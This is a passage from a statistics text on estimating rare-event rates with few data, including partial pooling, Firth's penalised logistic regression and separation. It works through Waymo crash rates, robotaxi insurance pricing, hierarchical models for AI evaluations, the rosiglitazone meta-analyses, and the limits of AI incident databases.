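The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ usually have to come from the groups themselves. Write $m=\alpha/\beta$ for the average rate and $\tau^2=\alpha/\beta^2$ for the variance of the true rates, so that $\beta=m/\tau^2$. A group with exposure $E$ then has an expected count of $Em$, and the variance of its count is

$$Em+E^2\tau^2.$$

The first term is ordinary Poisson variation, and the second is overdispersion caused by real differences between groups. If the counts vary no more than expected under the Poisson model, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is close to zero, $\beta$ is very large, and every group's estimated rate is close to the common rate. If they vary much more, $\beta$ is small and each group's estimate stays close to its own observed rate.

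The quick method, empirical Bayes, finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain all the counts together. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over the gamma distribution gives the negative binomial distribution,

$$P(y)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+y)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\,y!}\left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+E}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{E}{\beta+E}\right)^{y},$$

and the analyst chooses the values that make the product of these probabilities across groups as large as possible. Empirical Bayes then treats those values as if they were known exactly, which makes the intervals too narrow when there are few groups.

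A full hierarchical model puts a prior on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ too. Software draws thousands of pairs, favouring those that fit the counts well, and for each pair draws a rate for every group. The spread of these rates includes the uncertainty about $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which can be large. Suppose the average is still 2 per million miles, but a $\beta$ of 0.5 million miles fits the data about as well as one of 8 million. Fleet B's estimate is 4.0 with the first value and 2.2 with the second, and its interval has to account for both values of $\beta$.

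### Waymo's crashes in four cities

The rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which served as benchmarks for Tesla, come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Its results by city show why the choice between separate and pooled estimates matters. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. They reduced 1,692 federal crash records from all operators to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or involved no real crash. They read the narratives of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met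 this standard in about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

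The Austin row contains only two crashes, and the exact interval for the rate runs from 0.4 to 13, so taken alone it is weak evidence that Waymo is no safer there than a human driver.

Waymo's own rates in the four cities differ by little more than chance would produce (p = 0.25). A simple estimate from this variation gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 for the true rates and a $\beta$ of about 26 million miles. Austin's credibility is then only 2%, and its estimated rate falls to 1.33, 62% below the human rate.

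An analyst could just as reasonably pool the ratio of Waymo's crashes to the number human drivers would have had over the same miles. These ratios vary much more than chance would explain, from 0.24 in Phoenix to 0.65 in San Francisco and 1.04 in Austin. Austin's own record therefore gets more weight, about 24%, and its estimated ratio is 0.50. Four cities are too few to show which scale is better, but on either one the best guess for Austin is well below the human rate.

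Later data support that guess. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin by June 2026, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.25. That rate is 84% below the benchmark, which is in line with Waymo's other cities, although the company produced the figures itself and its outcome and benchmark differ from the institute's.

### Pricing insurance for robotaxis

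An insurer has to set a price for a city before there is much of a crash record there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies credibility methods to 648 crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Its crash rates are much higher than the institute's because they include many minor collisions.

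| City | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Credibility | Pooled estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 46% | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 39% | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 32% | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 12% | 6.1 |

A credibility of 12% is surprisingly low for 74 crashes. If the counts followed the Poisson model, the differences between cities would give Austin a credibility of about 91% and an estimate of 9.7. Jang instead measured how much each city's rate varied between software versions and quarters. The published weights imply that this variation was about 26 times what the Poisson model predicts. Some of it may be real, but the federal crash file contains no mileage, so Jang had to estimate it from Waymo's published totals, and errors in those estimates probably explain part of the variation.

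Austin's high rate may come from an error in the mileage estimate. Jang divided the miles among cities by their shares of Waymo's cumulative mileage up to December 2025, and Austin's share was 6.3%. Waymo's later totals imply that Austin added about 10 million miles in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all the time before. If its cars drove at a steady pace within each year, they covered about 12 million miles in Jang's period, rather than the 7.3 million in the paper. The raw rate would then be about 6, close to the average. Pooling gave a sensible estimate here, but it also made the error in the mileage harder to see.

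To test the models, Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crash count from the other three. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual counts, so higher is better. Complete pooling, which assumes one rate for all cities, scored −133, and ordinary partial pooling scored −28. The paper's abstract says partial pooling beat "no pooling", but the model it beat was complete pooling. No pooling can't be tested this way, because separate estimates can't predict a city that has no data. A more elaborate version of partial pooling, which used maps, census data and fatal crash records to let similar cities influence one another more, scored −30. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to detect an advantage for this version over one with a simpler measure of similarity.

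The forecasts for new cities look too low. The median forecasts are 0.7 crashes per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston, although no existing city had a rate below 2.9. Denver's 95% interval ends at 3.9, below the overall average of 5.6. The forecasts are probably low because the forecasting formula omits the effect of the software version. By the model's estimate, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes multiplies the rate by $e^{1.81}$, or about 6. Including that factor would raise the three medians to between 4 and 7. A posterior predictive check, which compares data simulated from the fitted model with the real data, is a good way to catch a problem like this.

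### AI evaluations with few runs

Evaluations of AI agents also produce small groups, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute, introduced hierarchical models and software for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. The models follow the structure of the tests, with attempts grouped into tasks, tasks into subdomains and subdomains into domains. Since attempts either succeed or fail, the models use the binomial distribution and pool the groups on the log-odds scale, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, where $p$ is the chance of success.

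Luettgau and colleagues give an example using GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task for each model and setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time, so ten attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. They found that a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own chance of success, fitted the results better than an ordinary binomial model. Safety tests with repeated runs also need a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks.

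Pooling can change what an overall figure measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Its score on this combined set of questions is 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model instead estimates performance in an average domain, which it puts midway between the two scores. Neither figure gives the failure rate in actual use, which depends on the mix of tasks users bring.

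The priors in this example would be risky to copy into a small study. The prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 percentage points when performance is near 50%. Data from thousands of questions easily override it. But with only 20 questions per domain and a true spread of 0.1, a domain's own results would have a credibility of about 5%, and the estimated scores would be nearly the same for every domain. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior alone and judges whether they are plausible. An analyst who expects an agent to fail 1% of the time in one domain and 20% in another would see from the simulations that this prior is too narrow.

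Declaring two models equivalent whenever one's interval lies entirely inside the other's is unsafe with little data. Suppose one agent fails 20 of 200 tests and another fails 1 of 10. With flat priors, the 95% intervals are about 7% to 15% and 2% to 41%. The agents would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second could easily fail three times as often. It is safer to set the largest acceptable difference and then calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller.

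### Checking a pooled estimate

With few groups, the prior for the spread between them largely determines the result. Jang began with a common default and got forecasts for new cities that spanned several orders of magnitude, so he switched to a tighter prior with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The posterior for the spread, based on all 648 crashes, had a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The data added almost no information about the spread because there were only four cities, and the model also included six city characteristics that could explain any difference between them. An analyst should always compare the prior and posterior in this way, refit the model with the prior's scale halved and doubled, and report how much the results change.

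Partial pooling also assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the counts, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate in one group than in another. A chatbot, a hiring system and a robotaxi are not exchangeable, and an average of their harm rates would be meaningless. Software versions may not be exchangeable either if the company released the later ones to fix known faults. In such cases, the analyst can add the known differences to the model as predictors, or pool only groups of the same kind. If there are enough groups, the analyst can check whether the assumption is roughly right by leaving out one group at a time and predicting it from the rest.

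The most serious danger for safety work is that shrinkage can hide a group that really is worse. Fleet B in the invented example had a raw rate of 6 and a pooled rate of 2.8. Under the prior, about 10% of fleets would have three or more crashes over that distance, so its record isn't remarkable. But the probability that its true rate exceeds 4, twice the average, is 13%, compared with 4% for a fleet with no data. A regulator deciding whether to inspect the fleet should look at that probability as well as the pooled rate.

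Using a single gamma distribution also assumes that fleets with extreme crash rates are very rare. Suppose another fleet has 6 crashes in 0.5 million miles, a raw rate of 12 per million miles. The original prior reduces this to 4.0. If the analyst instead assumes that 5% of fleets have a serious defect and average 10 crashes per million miles (with $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=0.4$), the estimate is 9.0, because a defect would plausibly explain such a bad record. Printing the raw and pooled rates side by side makes these cases easy to spot.

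Pooling can't remove a reporting bias that all the groups share. If every city records only 30% of its harmful events, the common average is 70% too low, and so are the city estimates that the model pulls towards it. Pooling still narrows the intervals, which makes the estimates look more reliable than they are.

The insurance institute's comparison depends on such a shared judgement. Teoh and colleagues started with 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars and judged that 64 were serious enough to count. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But that would be unfair to Waymo, because human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

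Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 excluded crashes were reportable. As a partial check, crash records across all operators mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes should have counted, its rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. The size of the benefit is therefore less certain than the interval of 0.25 to 0.40 suggests, but Waymo's rate still appears to be lower than the human rate.

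### Rosiglitazone and the trials with no events

Medical researchers have long argued about pooling rare harms from randomised trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, combined 42 trials. There were 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups. The pooled odds ratio was 1.43 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.98, p = 0.03), so the drug appeared to raise the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64 (p = 0.06).

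Adding up the patients from all the trials would have suggested the opposite, that rosiglitazone slightly lowered the risk of a heart attack. The 86 heart attacks with the drug occurred among 15,560 people and the 72 without it among 12,283, so the crude risks were 0.55% and 0.59%. But the trials differed in their patients, their length and the share of patients who received the drug. One large trial, ADOPT, had twice as many patients on other drugs as on rosiglitazone. A fair analysis therefore compares patients within each trial and then pools the comparisons.

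Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which suits rare events. For trial $i$, let $O_i$ be the number of events in the drug group, $E_i$ the number expected there if the drug has no effect, and $V_i$ the variance of $O_i$ under that assumption. Then

$$\ln(\text{odds ratio})=\frac{\sum_i(O_i-E_i)}{\sum_i V_i}.$$

In a trial with no events, all three quantities are zero, so the trial contributes nothing. The researchers left out six such trials. Critics objected that thousands of patients who took the drug without having a heart attack should count as evidence of safety. In a reanalysis that addressed this objection, summarised by NEJM Clinician, the estimated increase in cardiovascular deaths fell from 64% to between 17% and 51%, depending on the method.

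Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, found 12 more trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, making 54 in all. To include these trials, they switched from odds ratios to the difference in risk between the two groups, which is zero in a trial with no events. The p-values rose to 0.06 for heart attacks and 0.16 for cardiovascular deaths, so neither result was significant. But when they went back to odds ratios and kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups, both results were significant, with p-values of 0.01 and 0.03. Different reasonable choices of trials and methods could therefore make both results significant or neither.

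The no-event trials are probably not what moved the p-value, though. The pooled difference is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{n_{1i}\,n_{2i}}{n_{1i}+n_{2i}},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference in risk in trial $i$, and $n_{1i}$ and $n_{2i}$ are the sizes of its two groups. A no-event trial adds nothing to the top of this fraction and increases the bottom. In the usual formula, it affects the standard error in exactly the same way. If the no-event trials doubled the total weight, they would halve both the estimated difference and its standard error, leaving the p-value unchanged. The rise from 0.03 to 0.06 must therefore come mainly from switching to risk differences, which weight trials by their size rather than by their number of events.

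A trial with no events provides evidence about a drug's relative risk only if the analyst pools the underlying risk across trials. Suppose a trial has 500 patients on the drug, 500 on a comparison treatment and no events. If nothing is known about these patients' normal risk, it might be almost zero, and the result can't distinguish a harmless drug from one that triples the risk. If similar trials suggest a normal risk of 0.5%, the drug group would have 2.5 events on average if the drug is harmless and 7.5 if it triples the risk. The probability of no events in that group is 8% with a harmless drug and 0.06% with one that triples the risk, so seeing none is strong evidence against a tripling.

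Röver, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, describe a hierarchical model of this kind. Of the 54 rosiglitazone trials in their dataset, 15 had no events in either group and another 21 had events in only one. The model partially pools the trials' baseline risks and can also let the drug's effect vary between trials. It also accounts for how long patients were observed. In 66% of the trials, a higher proportion of the comparison patients dropped out, so doctors would have observed the rosiglitazone patients for longer on average and recorded more heart attacks among them even if the drug was harmless.

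Pooling the normal risks makes the result depend partly on comparisons between patients in different trials, which randomisation does not protect from bias. The crude totals, which made the drug look slightly beneficial, are an extreme case of the same problem. A careful analyst would also fit the model with separate normal risks and see whether the conclusion changes.

Later evidence was mixed. An updated analysis of 56 trials by Nissen and Wolski estimated a 28% to 39% increase in heart attacks, and including trials with no events made little difference (Medical Xpress, 2010). But *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* notes that RECORD, a long trial designed to study cardiovascular harm, found no increase in heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, and that an independent review of its data confirmed this.

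Anyone who pools safety tests of two AI agents across many benchmarks will face the same choice, since most benchmarks will record no serious failures for either agent. The analyst should decide how to treat those benchmarks before seeing the results, and report both the ratio of the failure rates and the difference between them.

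## Regression when some categories have few or no events

Groups with little data often differ in known ways, such as what an agent has permission to do or which sector it works in. Regression estimates how risk varies with several of these differences at once. Logistic regression suits outcomes that either happen or don't. If $p$ is the probability of harm, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_qx_q.$$

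Each predictor $x$ has a coefficient $\beta$, and $e^{\beta}$ is its odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of harm multiply when $x$ rises by 1 and the other predictors stay the same. Poisson regression does the same for an expected count $\mu$ and allows for the exposure $E$:

$$\ln\mu=\ln E+\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_qx_q.$$

Here $e^{\beta}$ is a ratio of rates. Software usually fits both models by maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. This method works well when every category has plenty of events, but it can fail completely when a category has none.

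### Separation

In an invented example, a company reviews 75 deployments of an AI agent.

| | Harmful outcome | No harmful outcome | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent could write to live systems | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Agent could not | 0 | 35 | 35 |

The ordinary odds ratio is $(6\times35)/(34\times0)$, which is infinite. The likelihood keeps rising as the estimated risk without write access approaches zero, so $\beta_0$ goes to minus infinity and $\beta_1$ to plus infinity. Statisticians call it separation when a predictor, or a combination of predictors, splits events from non-events perfectly. Here the split is perfect only among agents without write access (quasi-complete separation), but that is enough to prevent a finite estimate.

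The program rarely reports an infinite coefficient, because it stops once further steps barely improve the fit. For this table, the standard routine in the statistics language R stops at a coefficient of about 19 with a standard error of about 3,000, which gives an odds ratio above 100 million and a p-value of 0.99. A reader could conclude from the odds ratio that write access is extremely dangerous, or from the p-value that it makes no difference. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, warn that such estimates are arbitrary and vary with the program's stopping rule. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't require estimating a coefficient, gives p = 0.027.

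Separation also occurs in real incident data. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk behind each AI incident. In 1,049 cases, the company had not. Among these, the company later gave a warning after 17 of 50 incidents of economic and cultural devaluation, but after 0 of 65 harms to the information ecosystem and 0 of 62 disinformation incidents. A logistic regression of later warnings on risk type would have infinite coefficients for the last two types.

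Dropping a predictor because one of its categories has no events is a poor solution, since that predictor may be the strongest one in the data. Before choosing another method, an analyst should check whether the harm was even possible in that category. An agent that can't write to live systems can't delete live files, for example, so no regression is necessary. The methods below are for cases where the harm was possible but did not happen, such as when an agent could have leaked data but didn't.

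### Firth's penalty

In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed adding a penalty to the log-likelihood:

$$\ln L^*(\beta)=\ln L(\beta)+\tfrac12\ln|I(\beta)|.$$

$I(\beta)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data would pin down the coefficients, and the bars denote its determinant. Write $p_1$ for the risk with write access and $p_0$ for the risk without it. For the table above,

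$$|I(\beta)|=40\,p_1(1-p_1)\times35\,p_0(1-p_0).$$

Apart from a constant, the penalty is therefore half of $\ln p_1+\ln(1-p_1)+\ln p_0+\ln(1-p_0)$. The log-likelihood is $6\ln p_1+34\ln(1-p_1)+0\ln p_0+35\ln(1-p_0)$, so the penalty has the same effect as adding one half to each of the four cells. The odds ratio becomes

$$\frac{6.5\times35.5}{34.5\times0.5}=13.4.$$

The estimate stays finite because $\ln p_0$ falls without limit as $p_0$ approaches zero. Firth chose this penalty because it cancels the largest term in the small-sample bias of maximum likelihood. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is the Jeffreys prior. In a Poisson regression with two groups, it adds one half to each count.

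The interval for the odds ratio depends on the method. The usual Wald interval takes 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate on the log scale and gives 0.7 to 247. The profile interval, which keeps every odds ratio whose best penalised log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, gives 1.5 to about 1,770. Only the Wald interval includes 1, the value at which write access makes no difference. The profile interval is more trustworthy here, because the data are strong evidence against small odds ratios but only weak evidence against very large ones, whereas the Wald interval assumes symmetry. The company therefore has fair evidence that write access is associated with more harm, but very little evidence about how much more.

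Firth's method has a cost, which Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, examine in detail. The half-events it adds are evenly split between harm and no harm, so it pulls predicted probabilities towards one half. In the invented table it predicts a risk of 15.9% with write access and 1.4% without, or 6.8 harmful outcomes in total when there were 6. The distortion grows with the number of predictors. If there are $k$ events among $N$ observations and $q$ predictors, the average prediction is roughly

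$$\frac{k+(q+1)/2}{N+q+1}.$$

With five predictors instead of one, the company's average predicted risk would be about 11%, against an observed 8%.

Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections. The first keeps Firth's odds ratio and re-estimates only the intercept $\beta_0$ so that the predictions add up to the observed 6 events, which gives predicted risks of 14.0% and 1.2%. The second keeps the artificial half-events but gives them a separate intercept, which gives predicted risks of 14.2% and 0.9% and raises the odds ratio to 18.5. In simulations, both corrections gave better predictions of individual risks than Firth's original method, and the researchers slightly prefer the second. But their simulated datasets each had more than 20 expected events, and they excluded the few that were separated, so the results are only indirect evidence about a table like this one.

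### Exact regression and explicit priors

Exact logistic regression extends Fisher's test to several predictors. It holds fixed the number of events and the totals for the other predictors, lists every arrangement of events that matches them, and calculates how unusual the observed one is. For the company's table, it gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio from 1.1 to infinity. The maximum-likelihood estimate is still not finite, so programs usually report a median-unbiased estimate. Here that estimate is 8.0, the odds ratio at which all six harms would fall in the write-access group half the time.

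The method assumes nothing about how large effects usually are and doesn't rely on large samples. But with several predictors, especially continuous ones, few other arrangements may match all the totals, and the result can be uninformative. *Sparse data bias* (Greenland, Mansournia and Altman, 2016) adds that the method's p-values tend to be too large and its intervals too wide.

Random shuffling is a related approach that works on larger datasets. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. Companies had warned in advance of 1% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and concentration of power, compared with the 29% expected if the type of risk made no difference. Shuffling works even when a category has no events, because it doesn't require estimating a coefficient for that category.

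A weakly informative prior adds a mild assumption about the size of the effect. Greenland and colleagues argue that ordinary maximum likelihood makes an absurd assumption, that an odds ratio of a million would be no more surprising than one of 2. Their remedy can be applied in ordinary software by adding two artificial records to the data, one harmful and one harmless, each with write access set to 1 and everything else, including the intercept, set to 0. This is equivalent to being 95% sure in advance that the odds ratio for write access lies between 1/39 and 39. Giving the records more weight narrows that range, and less weight widens it.

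| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 2.6 to infinity |
| Exact | 8.0 | 1.1 to infinity |
| Firth | 13.4 | 1.5 to 1,770 |
| Prior range 1/648 to 648 | 13.0 | 1.5 to 1,720 |
| Prior range 1/39 to 39 | 6.9 | 1.2 to 131 |
| Prior range 1/4 to 4 | 2.3 | 0.8 to 7.7 |

The table uses profile intervals for every method except the exact one. The upper limit comes almost entirely from the prior. A prior range of 1/4 to 4 might suit a predictor that can have only a modest effect, but it is hard to defend for a permission that makes whole kinds of harm possible. A hierarchical model makes the prior somewhat less arbitrary by estimating its width from other groups, if there are enough of them.

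The choice of method matters less once each cell has a few events. Puhr and colleagues reanalysed 440 heart operations with 16 complications, eight among the 90 patients who had conventional surgical access and eight among the 350 who had a newer closure device. With five predictors, the odds ratio was 5.7 by maximum likelihood, 5.4 by Firth's method and 4.9 to 5.0 with two common weak priors. Only ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients more, gave a very different estimate, 3.1.

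### King and Zeng's rare-event correction

King and Zeng (2001) showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression can badly underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars, even with thousands of observations. Part of the error comes from bias in the coefficients, which they correct. The rest comes from treating the estimated coefficients as exact. At low probabilities the logistic curve bends upwards, so averaging over a range of plausible coefficients gives a higher risk than using only the best estimate. They add an approximation of this difference to the estimated probability.

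King and Zeng's correction to the coefficients starts from the maximum-likelihood estimates, so it can't be used when the data are separated. Puhr and colleagues applied the second step to Firth's estimates instead and found that it exactly doubles the upward bias in the average prediction. For the company, the predicted risks would be 16.7% and 2.8%, which imply 7.7 harmful outcomes when 6 were observed. King and Zeng accept some bias to reduce overall error, but in Puhr and colleagues' simulations of rare events, this correction had the largest errors in almost every setting. It did better in a quick check with balanced outcomes, so the ranking depends on the data. In the invented table, Firth's 1.4% is already the average over the posterior implied by his own prior, so the correction averages a second time.

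### Sparse-data bias

Odds ratios can be far too large even when no cell is empty. Greenland and colleagues call this sparse-data bias, and its typical sign is that estimates move further from 1 as the analyst adds covariates. They cite a study of which joint-replacement patients were admitted to intensive care. The odds ratio for having ever smoked was 10.6 before adjustment and 65 in a model with 12 variables, with an interval from 6 to 672. The odds ratio for cemented joints rose from 1.02, which indicates almost no association, to 56.

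Each covariate divides the data into smaller cells, and in small cells the model mistakes chance patterns for strong effects. Matched pairs are an extreme case. Suppose an analyst pairs each agent that has write access with a similar one that hasn't, and gives every pair its own intercept. If the true odds ratio is 3, the maximum-likelihood estimate settles at 9, the square of the true value, and collecting more pairs never corrects it, because every new pair brings another intercept to estimate. (Conditional logistic regression, which removes the pair intercepts from the calculation, avoids the problem.)

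Adjusting for a real confounder can also move an estimate away from 1, so the drift is only a warning. It helps to predict which way adjustment should move the estimate. In a study of stroke and phenylpropanolamine, an ingredient of appetite suppressants, Greenland and colleagues expected adjustment to lower the odds ratio, because people who take suppressants probably have a higher risk of stroke anyway. Instead it rose from 12 to 16, and only one person without a stroke in the study had taken the drug.

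The simplest check is to change the label of one case. If a second look at the company's records showed that one of the six harmful deployments had lacked write access, the odds ratio would fall from infinity to 5.1, Firth's estimate would fall from 13.4 to 3.8, and the p-value from Fisher's test would rise from 0.027 to 0.20. Careful readers often disagree about AI incidents, so a result that depends on one label is weak evidence.

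### Ten events per variable

A popular rule is that a logistic regression needs at least ten events per variable. This ratio is the smaller of the number of events and the number of non-events, divided by the number of coefficients excluding the intercept. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* stresses counting coefficients rather than named variables. For instance, a single predictor for MIT's seven risk domains uses six coefficients.

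The rule of at least ten events per variable comes from a 1996 simulation study, in which Peduzzi and colleagues found no major problems at ten or above. Vittinghoff and McCulloch argued in 2007 that the rule was too strict, since serious problems mostly occurred between two and four events per variable. In 2011, Courvoisier and colleagues found substantial problems even above ten.

van Smeden and colleagues ran 465 simulated scenarios of 10,000 datasets each to find out why the studies disagreed. A large part of the answer was separation. Earlier researchers had mostly thrown separated datasets away, which removes the very samples where the association looks strongest. In one scenario with four events per variable and a true coefficient of 1.39, the average error ranged from 0.19 to 41 depending only on how the researchers detected and handled separation. With Firth's method, which can use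 every dataset, it was 0.01.

They also found that, at a fixed number of events per variable, bias shrinks as non-events increase and grows with the true effect. They concluded that the evidence for the rule is weak. I would not take this to mean that any model can be fitted, however few the events. Their results show that Firth's method removes most of the bias in small samples, but it doesn't make the confidence intervals narrow.

 

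Meeting the rule of ten events per variable does not guarantee reliable estimates. The joint-replacement study met it exactly, with 120 events and 12 variables, and still produced an odds ratio of 65. The rule is also easy to misapply. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* planned for ten patients per variable rather than ten events, and recruited 115 patients, of whom only 18 had the outcome. Its model with six covariates had three events for each, and the paper acknowledges that the coefficients may be biased and unstable.

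### Incident databases have no safe deployments

The company could compare harmful deployments with harmless ones because it had records of both. A public incident database would contain, at best, the six harmful ones. All six involved write access, but that would also be true if every deployment had write access and it had no effect.

A regression on incidents alone can describe which recorded incidents are severe, or which ones prompt a company to warn its investors, but it can't estimate what raises the risk of an incident. In an invented example, 1,000 deployments without human approval of the agent's actions produce 80 mild harms and 10 severe ones, while 1,000 with approval produce 20 mild and 5 severe. Approval halves the rate of severe harm. Yet 20% of the incidents with approval are severe, compared with 11% of those without, so a regression on the incidents gives approval an odds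 ratio of 2 for severity. Approval looks harmful in this regression because it reduces mild incidents by 75% and severe ones by only 50%.

Selection into the record can also create associations from nothing. Suppose that severity has no connection with whether a company is well known. The press reports 80% of severe harms at any company, 20% of mild harms at well-known companies and 2% of mild harms at obscure ones (all invented). Let $r_{ij}$ be the reporting probability, where $i$ is 1 for a well-known company and $j$ is 1 for a severe harm. Then

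$$\text{recorded odds ratio}=\text{true odds ratio}\times\frac{r_{11}\,r_{00}}{r_{10}\,r_{01}}=1\times\frac{0.8\times0.02}{0.2\times0.8}=0.1.$$

The odds that an incident is severe appear to be one-tenth as high at well-known companies as elsewhere, only because mild incidents elsewhere go unreported. The bias disappears if fame multiplies the reporting probability by the same factor for mild and severe harms. More data and better regression penalties don't remove the bias, since they only make the estimated odds ratio of 0.1 more precise.

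Researchers who work with these databases often acknowledge this limit. MIT warns users of its tracker about sampling bias from voluntary reporting, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says its results apply to the AI Incident Database, not to AI harms in general. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and chose to report only counts, without fitting models or testing hypotheses.

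*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes what a regression would need in order to show that automation makes failures more harmful. The regression would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, as well as experts to code the level of automation and data on the deployments from which the incidents came. The AI Incident Database has enough incidents, but it doesn't record the level of automation or include the deployment data. The paper's proposed equations also use harm as the outcome, which would be nearly constant in a database of harms.

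Companies could supply the missing comparison cheaply. King and Zeng recommend collecting every event and a small random sample of non-events, a design that epidemiologists call case-control. In their data on pairs of countries, only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were wars, and most of the peaceful ones added little information. Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs, 40 of them harmful (invented again). It could study the 40 and a random 400 of the others, and the standard errors would be only about 5% larger than if it had studied them all. The odds ratios need no adjustment. To recover actual risks, the analyst subtracts from the intercept

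$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\times\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the share of harmful runs in the population and $\bar y$ their share in the sample. Here the correction is 5.5. The harmless runs have to come from the same population as the harmful ones. Taking incidents from newspapers and safe runs from one company's logs would mix up the causes of harm with the causes of publicity.

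### A published regression on severity

Few researchers have published regressions on AI incident records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* includes one on self-driving vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025. It gives each incident a severity weight, fits one straight line over time to the monthly totals of these weights and another to the monthly incident counts, and compares the two trends.

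Each line has a single slope and up to 144 monthly totals, but 96% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor. The AI Incident Database held only about 1,200 incidents of all kinds at the time, so at most 48 self-driving incidents can have had a higher rating, and probably far fewer did. That leaves an average of no more than one higher-rated incident every three months for estimating the slope.

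Weighting incidents by severity adds little here because nearly all the ratings are at the bottom of the scale. If every incident had the same weight $w$, a month with $n$ incidents would have a severity total of $wn$, and the severity and count series would be identical after the standardisation that the analysis applies to both. When nearly all the weights are the same, the severity trend will look much like the count trend, whether or not serious incidents are becoming more common. The paper acknowledges that its analysis has limited power to distinguish the two trends, and that its severity field seems to reflect regulatory or societal impact more than physical injury.

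A logistic regression with "worse than minor" as the outcome and the year as the predictor would address severity more directly. Even with all 48 events, the rule of ten would allow at most four coefficients, and the result would still describe only recorded incidents.

A large table of ratings can still contain few events. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses an export of MIT's tracker with 1,498 incidents, each rated for ten kinds of harm in three ways, which makes 44,940 ratings. Ratings of the same incident are not independent, so an analyst calculating events per coefficient should count severe incidents, not severe ratings. The smallest risk domain in the export has only 24 incidents of any severity.

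### Choosing a model or declining to fit one

1. State the population and the outcome. If the data contain only incidents, ask a question about incidents, or find a sample of comparable safe cases.
2. Tabulate the outcome against each predictor. Look for empty cells, decide whether any zero is a matter of logic, and see what happens if one case changes its label.
3. Divide the smaller of events and non-events by the number of coefficients. With fewer than about five per coefficient, cut the model to one or two predictors chosen before looking at the results. With only a handful of events in total, a table and an exact test are usually enough.
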